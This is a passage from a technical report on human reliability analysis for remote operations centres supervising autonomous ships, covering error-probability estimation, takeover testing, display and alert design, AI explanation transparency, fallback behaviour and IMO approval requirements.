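Defenders of HRA can also reply that many decisions do not need an accurate HEP. To choose between two control-room designs, or decide which hazard to tackle first, an analyst only needs to rank them correctly. Suppose each estimate has a 90% chance of being within a factor of five of the truth, with independent lognormal errors. If one design's true HEP is ten times the other's, the estimates will rank them wrongly about 5% of the time. If it is three times the other's, this rises to 21%. Errors that both estimates share cancel out,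 so if these make up half the variance of each estimate's error, the 21% falls to 13%.

This reply works for large differences, and the nuclear results are broadly consistent with it. It is less convincing for two similar screen layouts. It also does not help a flag state decide whether three ships per operator would keep late takeovers below a fixed limit, because that decision requires an absolute number.

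### How many takeovers would be enough?

Suppose a company claims that its operators fail in fewer than 1% of takeovers. If the true HEP were exactly 1%, the chance of *n* takeovers without a failure would be 0.99 to the power *n*. To support the claim with 95% confidence, that chance has to be no more than 5%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = 298.1

The company therefore needs 299 takeovers in a row without a failure. A convenient shortcut is to divide 3 by the HEP. One failure raises the number considerably:

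| Claim, with 95% confidence | Takeovers needed with no failures | Takeovers needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| HEP below 10% | 29 | 46 |
| HEP below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| HEP below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Good operators can easily fail this test. If their true HEP is 0.5%, half the limit, they have only a 22% chance of completing 299 takeovers without a failure. A company would be wise to plan a test with more trials that allows a few failures.

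The calculation also assumes that the takeovers are independent and alike. Ten operators who each complete 30 takeovers provide less evidence than 300 operators who complete one each, because a careful operator tends to succeed every time. If the correlation between results from the same operator were 0.1, the ten operators' 300 takeovers would provide as much evidence as about 77 independent ones. If none of them failed, they would support a claim that the error probability is below 4%.

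A ship that requests 40 takeovers a year would take seven and a half years to reach 299, and a fleet of ten such ships would take about nine months. Unannounced failures take much longer to accumulate. In the earlier risk example, the old AI had ten in 10,000 hours, so one ship would need 34 years of continuous sailing to reach 299. The improved AI had 1.6 in the same time, which raises this to 213 years. Improving the AI therefore lengthens the time needed to show from experience at sea that the operator can catch its mistakes.

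### Where the data could come from

In a simulator, researchers can stage in a few weeks unannounced failures that would take decades to occur on a ship, and they know exactly when each one begins. But the participants expect something to happen. Comparing announced takeovers in simulators and at sea could help to measure how much this expectation matters. If operators took over late three times as often at work as in the simulator, an analyst would have reason to raise the other error probabilities estimated in the simulator too. The correction might have to be larger for unannounced failures, since expecting trouble probably helps people notice a problem more than it helps them respond to an alarm.

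In August 2026, CNA reported that Singapore was introducing confidential reporting of near misses in the maritime industry. Such reports cover real work and can reveal kinds of error that no analyst had listed. But they are a poor basis for estimating a human error probability, because nobody reports the occasions when all went well.

Remote operations centre (ROC) logs could supply the missing number of opportunities for error, which is needed to calculate an error probability, if they recorded every takeover request, the response time and the outcome. Neither incident reports nor logs include failures that nobody noticed. A company could find some of these by running its stored radar and camera recordings through newer perception software, then checking whether the operator reacted to boats that the older version missed.

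Analysts do not have to wait for 299 takeovers before using such data. With Bayesian updating, they start from an existing estimate and revise it as results come in. The simplest version treats the starting estimate as if it were a number of takeovers already observed:

Updated HEP = (prior failures + observed failures) ÷ (prior takeovers + observed takeovers)

Suppose experts estimate an HEP of 0.10, and the analyst gives their opinion the weight of ten takeovers, one of them a failure. The ROC then logs 200 takeovers, five of them late. The updated HEP is (1 + 5) ÷ (10 + 200), or 0.029, close to the observed rate of 0.025. If the analyst had trusted the experts' overly narrow range and given their opinion the weight of 100 takeovers, the updated HEP would be (10 + 5) ÷ (100 + 200), or 0.05, and it would take more data to correct the estimate.

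The nuclear researchers avoided this problem in the later tests by using a prior with very little weight, equivalent to half a failure in one trial. The resulting range was very wide. NRC calculated that 14 crews without a failure are compatible with an HEP anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.13.

A major software update makes the older takeovers less relevant, but the analyst can still use them with less weight. Halving the counts in the example, from six failures in 210 takeovers to three in 105, leaves the HEP at 0.029 and lets new results change it about twice as fast. The analyst still needs to count unannounced failures separately.

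## How are the results used to design and approve a control room?

Even uncertain error probabilities can help a designer choose between remedies, provided the designer also checks how each remedy affects the other errors. In an earlier example, an operator with three ships had a 0.05 chance of sending an order to the wrong one, and a 0.106 chance of making at least one of four errors. A prompt to confirm each order might halve the wrong-ship errors, but it would also take time. If that delay raised the chance of a late manoeuvre from 0.03 to 0.05, the total chance of error would fall only to 0.101. The workstation could instead lock its controls to the ship that requested help until the operator releases them. If that eliminated the wrong-ship error, the total would fall to 0.059. IMO also prefers eliminating a hazard through design where possible, and mitigating it otherwise.

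### Earlier warnings and a minimum time

An earlier warning should reduce late takeovers. The ferry experiment supports this, since participants did better with 60 seconds than with 20. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to warn the supervisor earlier. A program predicts where the ship and the surrounding traffic will be in five seconds, reruns the collision-avoidance planner on that prediction, and repeats this until the planner first changes course or speed. The supervisor can then see the manoeuvre before the ship begins it. The program stops when its predictions become too unreliable, which limits how early the warning can come.

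Warning the operator earlier also causes more false alarms. If a ship needs 40 takeovers a year, and a system that warns ten minutes ahead also flags 160 encounters that would have resolved without a takeover, four out of five warnings are unnecessary. The operator may start to ignore the warnings.

A designer can also set a minimum time for takeover. Suppose simulator tests show that half of operators understand the situation and choose a manoeuvre within three minutes, but one in twenty needs more than seven. If the times follow a lognormal distribution, which allows for a few very slow responses, 99% are under ten minutes. The manoeuvre takes another two minutes, so the AI should issue its takeover request at least 12 minutes before the ship would reach the danger. For a ship approaching a stationary boat at 14 knots, that is 2.8 nautical miles away.

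If the ship's sensors detect small boats only at two miles, about 6% of responses will come too late. The company could fit better sensors, or limit the ship to ten knots where small boats are common, which restores the 12 minutes. The speed limit would then become part of the ship's operational envelope. The calculation covers slow responses but not wrong ones. It also needs a margin because people in a simulator are probably more alert than an operator at the end of a night watch.

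### Displays and alerts

In 2021, Porathe proposed a "quickly getting into the loop" display to prevent slow or mistaken diagnoses. It would open with the alarm and show only what the operator needs for decisions one to ten minutes ahead. The operator would also see how the AI interprets the situation, what it plans to do, and which other manoeuvres are available at a click. A timer would count down until the AI acts by itself, or the AI might already have started its preferred manoeuvre. A missed alert would then do no harm if the AI's plan was sound, but the operator would have to veto a bad plan in time.

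Porathe also suggests running a copy of the ship's AI ashore on the same data. If the link failed briefly, the copy would show what the ship was probably doing. The display would have to clearly label this picture as a prediction, or the operator could mistake it for live data. Both ideas came from desk research, without interviews or tests with operators.

In five sessions with a real boat, Christensen and colleagues asked operators to think aloud while they supervised and took over the vessel near a diver's flag. The operators wanted the display to show constantly and explicitly who was in control, and to label hazards on the camera picture so that they did not have to keep looking across at a map. They also wanted short texts and the time when the system last detected the hazard. This is a useful starting list for a designer, but the sessions were too few to measure errors.

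Designers can address missed alerts, and alerts attributed to the wrong ship, by reducing the number of alerts and ordering them better. IMO wants no more than one alert per situation where practicable, and as few high-priority alerts as possible. Each alert should give the operator enough information to understand the consequences. Its sound should lead the operator to the workstation that handles the problem, and only the person in charge of that task should have to respond. The Viking Sky case supports limiting each situation to one alert. If the ship's 18 brief oil alarms had appeared as one recurring warning, the crew might have noticed the pattern. But the ferry experiment did not vary the number or order of alerts, so an analyst cannot use it to estimate how many errors these changes would prevent.

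Better alerts do not help when a failure triggers no alert. A separate monitor can help by announcing some failures that would otherwise go unannounced. Christensen and colleagues describe a small, fast program that flags camera scenes unlike those the ship has encountered before. In the earlier risk example, announcing more of the AI's failures prevented far more losses of control than a better alarm did. Evidence for the monitor is still limited, because Christensen and colleagues tested it on a small scale and raised the alerts by hand in their trials on the water.

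### Explaining the AI's manoeuvre

In *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (2023), van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues define transparency as showing what a system is doing, why, and what it will do next. With this information, the operator can judge whether the AI's plan is sound, which should reduce wrong interventions and wrong approvals.

The main maritime evidence comes from van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* (2024). Van de Merwe reviewed 17 earlier articles, observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what information they use, and developed displays in workshops with five navigators. *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024) reports the controlled experiment that followed, with 34 navigators.

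The navigators interpreted information from a collision and grounding avoidance system in 16 traffic situations, at two levels of complexity. The display had four levels of transparency, which showed different amounts of information about the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data. Greater transparency improved situation awareness without adding to mental workload, but navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display included its reasoning. Complex traffic generally reduced awareness, increased workload and lengthened comprehension time, whatever the level of transparency. However, transparency cancelled out the effect of complexity on the navigators' understanding of what the situation meant.

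These results don't give an HEP, because the navigators' task was to interpret the display and not to take over. They do show why the same explanation could help in one takeover and harm in another. In the earlier IDHEAS example, operators took two minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 30 seconds, and had a 0.05 chance of a mistake. Suppose an explanation lowers that chance to 0.03 but adds 15 seconds to the average response:

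| Time available | HEP without the explanation | HEP with the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 0.072 | 0.095 |
| 4 minutes | 0.050 | 0.030 |

When operators have three minutes available, the extra reading time hurts more than the explanation helps. A designer could show the planned manoeuvre immediately and let operators open the reasoning if they have time.

Other experiments have found less benefit. Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024) report in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* that extra layers of information did not improve every level of situation awareness, and that participants tended towards passive decisions. A passive operator may interfere less with good plans but also allow more bad ones. The limit noted earlier for nuclear control rooms may also apply to ships. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency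 Design Principle*, transparency did not help with automation that carried out whole procedures. Such automation resembles a navigation system that plans and executes a manoeuvre.

Jose and colleagues tried to make explanations shorter by comparing the AI's manoeuvre with an alternative. Their planner gives each possible manoeuvre penalty points for collision risk, breaches of the collision regulations, departures from the planned course and speed, and a few other things, then picks the manoeuvre with the lowest total. Suppose a starboard turn scores 2 for risk, 0 for the regulations and 5 for leaving the course, and a port turn scores 3, 8 and 4. The planner picks the starboard turn because its total is 7, compared with 15 for the port turn. Its largest advantage is on the regulations, so the explanation cites the relevant rule. The explanation does not mention that the port turn would stay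 closer to the planned course, because the method considers only the penalties that are lower for the AI's choice.

Four experienced officers each tried these explanations in four simulated encounters. The explanations helped them understand the system's objectives and were most valuable when several vessels were nearby, but could also add to their workload. Jose and colleagues therefore suggest offering explanations on demand or only in certain situations. The simulated AI had the exact positions of the other vessels. At sea, an AI could miss an unlit boat and give an equally convincing reason for steering towards it.

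In their review of interfaces, Zhang and colleagues propose estimating the operator's mental state in real time and adjusting the explanations to it. This might avoid overload, but the estimate could be wrong, so the analyst would have to consider what happens if the system hides information the operator needs.

Operators must also be willing to use the support. The 2026 survey *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* asked seafarers and students whether an assistant's advice had changed what they intended to do, and most disagreed. This need not indicate distrust, because the assistant was always right and their own judgements generally matched the correct answers, so they had little reason to change their minds. They found its output easy to understand and were neutral about statements that expressed trust in it. Neither trust nor anxiety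 about technology differed significantly with age or time at sea, so a company has no good reason to assume that older captains will resist such a system. However, 100 of the 166 people who opened the survey did not complete it, and the rest judged still images, so the results are better evidence about acceptance than about errors.

### Practice

Simulator practice addresses skill decay and slow or clumsy takeovers. IMO wants remote operators to train in remote operation, demonstrate that they can do their tasks, and become familiar with the particular ROC and ship. If there is a crew on board, the crew and the remote operators should hold emergency drills together. IMO does not specify a number of training hours or scenarios. According to Neurohr and colleagues, a study for EMSA developed a catalogue of skills from the tasks of remote operators on three types of ship, as the foundation for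 a basic and an advanced curriculum.

An HRA can help trainers choose scenarios. Unannounced failures caused most of the losses of control in the earlier risk example, but a course built around alarms would give operators hardly any practice in handling such failures. The study by Pazouki and colleagues suggests that training may help, but it is too small to show how much training helps or how often operators need to repeat it.

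### When nobody responds

A fallback state limits the harm when the operator responds late or not at all. IMO wants the company to define each fallback in advance, assess its risks and be able to test it. Depending on the risk assessment, the ship may need more than one independent fallback. Stopping is not always the safest fallback. Porathe points out that a ship that has lost its link in mid-ocean, with no other vessel within 30 nautical miles, might as well continue for a while. In a busy lane of the English Channel, it would do better to leave the lane before stopping.

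A short list of fallbacks works poorly when the right action depends on what something means, such as a flag that warns of divers. For these cases, Christensen and colleagues tested vision-language models, which interpret both images and text. A conventional program draws several short routes over open water onto the camera picture. The model then selects a route or the option to hold position, and gives a brief reason. The operator can override it with a joystick at any time. The ship keeps its overall voyage plan, because the MASS Code requires the master's approval for any change to it.

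The test used 40 harbour scenes, ten each with a fire, a diver's flag, a person overboard or an unusual sign. At least 11 people judged each scene, and a choice counted as acceptable if 60% of them accepted it. The best model, a version of GPT-5, made an acceptable choice in 68% of scenes. Always holding position was acceptable in 45% of scenes, and always choosing the route furthest to starboard in 50%. With so few scenes, the 95% confidence intervals overlap (52–80% for the model and 35–65% for the starboard rule), so the size of the model's advantage is uncertain.

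The models had the most trouble with small objects. Some models missed a flag or a swimmer but still recommended slowing down and keeping clear, so an operator could easily think the model had identified the danger.

The models were also slow. The best one took 16 seconds to answer. The one on the boat took about 30 seconds in five trials on the water, which is longer than the 20 seconds some participants had in the ferry experiment. Another model answered in seven seconds and made acceptable choices in 60% of scenes. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones will probably do better. They would still depend on the camera, though, so the salt-covered lens in the earlier example would disable this fallback too.

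### What an approval requires

Under the MASS Code, a company applies to the flag state for approval of the ship and its ROC. The basic requirement is that they provide the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. The company's risk assessment must cover the ROC's functions and consider events that could affect several systems at once, such as fog or the failure of a shared sensor. It should rely mainly on independent layers of protection, with more layers where the risk is higher.

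IMO sets no maximum HEP and requires no particular HRA method. It refers in a footnote to general risk standards, STPA and EMSA's risk assessment tool, and leaves the company and the flag state to agree on the evaluation criteria. An analyst could support the comparison with a conventional ship by rating the same tasks for a bridge officer and a remote operator, as Gargadennec did for the ferry. The analyst would also have to add the risk of errors that are new to remote operation, such as sending orders to the wrong ship.

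The requirement for "ample time and sufficient information" applies whether operators take direct control or supervise. IMO also says that they should always be able and prepared to take over "without risk to the outcome of the task". No ROC could meet this literally, since no operator has an HEP of zero. A company would have to persuade the flag state that the remaining risk is tolerable, and an HEP with a realistic uncertainty range would make that discussion more concrete.

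Remote operators should help validate the system in real-case scenarios before the ship and ROC are certified. IMO does not specify how many operators should take part, how many takeovers they should complete, or how many takeovers may fail. Twenty takeovers without a failure, for example, would still be compatible with an HEP of up to 14%. Simulators can provide more trials, but IMO does not allow them to replace full-scale tests. A company can also gather data under provisional certificates, which allow a ship and ROC to begin operating during testing.

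The requirement for a simple, immediate and independent override addresses a different problem, where the system stops the operator's correct decision from taking effect. An instant override does not give the operator time to understand the situation, so a company has to show that it meets both requirements. An override from ashore also needs a working data link.

If the company changes the systems or the way it operates after approval, it should repeat the affected part of the risk assessment. IMO gives the example of a ROC that is approved for one ship and then adds a second, in which case the flag state may need to review the original assumptions. An HRA would show that operators could now send orders to the wrong ship and that both ships may need help at once. A software update can change the operator's task just as much, and IMO also wants the company to re-evaluate its concept of operations,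 the document that describes how the ship will work, after hardware and software changes.

### RBAT, class rules and a hazard database

As Neurohr and colleagues describe EMSA's Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT), the analyst works through 19 steps in five parts: describing how the ship uses automation, identifying hazards, analysing mitigations, assessing risk, and controlling risk. The risk level of each scenario depends on how severe the worst outcome would be, how effective the mitigations are, and how exposed the ship is to the conditions that make the accident possible.

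RBAT treats human intervention as a mitigation. The analyst identifies the scenarios in which the ROC must step in, the information it needs, and whether the system's design allows the intervention. An active supervisor keeps watching, while a passive one waits for an alert. The operator's workload and response time affect how much protection the analyst can claim. If the AI overlooks an unlit boat, for example, a passive supervisor receives no alert and adds no protection. An active supervisor might notice the boat, but the analyst needs grounds for calling that protection effective. If a simulator test shows that operators miss 30% of such boats, the company can hardly present their supervision as a strong safeguard. An HRA can therefore inform an RBAT assessment even though the tool does not require an HEP.

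A flag state can authorise a classification society to issue the Code's certificates, and some societies publish their own guidance. In 2024, DNV introduced class notations for autonomous and remotely operated ships, with separate notations for navigation, engineering, operations and safety. Each records the mode of operation and where control is located. DNV also has a guideline on how to get a new concept approved, and a standard for the skills that remote operators need. An analyst can use that standard as a checklist when rating the PSF for training, since a missing skill may cause an error.

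Companies now assess a ROC as part of each ship's risk assessment, so they repeat much of the work for the next ship. In 2025, Neurohr and colleagues proposed a database of technical and human hazards for a generic ROC, which companies could reuse for different pairs of ship and ROC. They derived its categories from a general description of what a ROC and a ship do and how they connect. The database is still a concept and has not been shown to save time or catch hazards that analysts would otherwise miss.

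A list of hazards would be easier to reuse in another ROC than the probabilities of those hazards. "Sends an order to the wrong ship" belongs on the list for any ROC that supervises several ships, but its HEP depends on the controls and on how often the operator switches between ships. The database could store the error with the PSFs that affect it, and each company could estimate the HEP for its own control room.

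### Where an HRA would fit

An HRA fits most naturally in the task allocation summary, where the company describes how it divides tasks between people and software in normal, abnormal and emergency situations. IMO wants this document to make it possible to evaluate the operators' expected workload and how well the system supports their thinking. A task analysis would provide much of the information for this. An HRA also fits in the verification and validation plan, which has to cover high-risk functions, unexpected inputs and the system's reaction to faults. The HRA could identify the takeovers that most need testing.

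| Step in the approval | What IMO asks for | What an HRA could add |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary design development | Concept of operations and a high-level risk assessment | A first list of operator errors, without HEPs |
| Preliminary design approval | Detailed risk assessment, task allocation summary, and verification and validation plan | Task analysis, estimated HEPs with ranges, and the reasons for each PSF rating |
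| Testing | Test reports from simulation and full-scale trials | Response times and failure counts for the riskiest takeovers |
| Final approval | Evidence that the design meets the agreed requirements, and any operating restrictions | A minimum takeover time and a limit on ships per operator |
| Operation | A new assessment of whatever has changed | HEPs updated from ROC logs |

The last row depends on how long the company keeps its logs. The IMO wants them to be detailed enough to reconstruct the ship's operations, including the software's decisions, but requires companies to keep them for only 30 days. A ship that makes 40 takeover requests a year makes about three in 30 days, so a company that wants to update its human error probabilities has to keep the logs for years.
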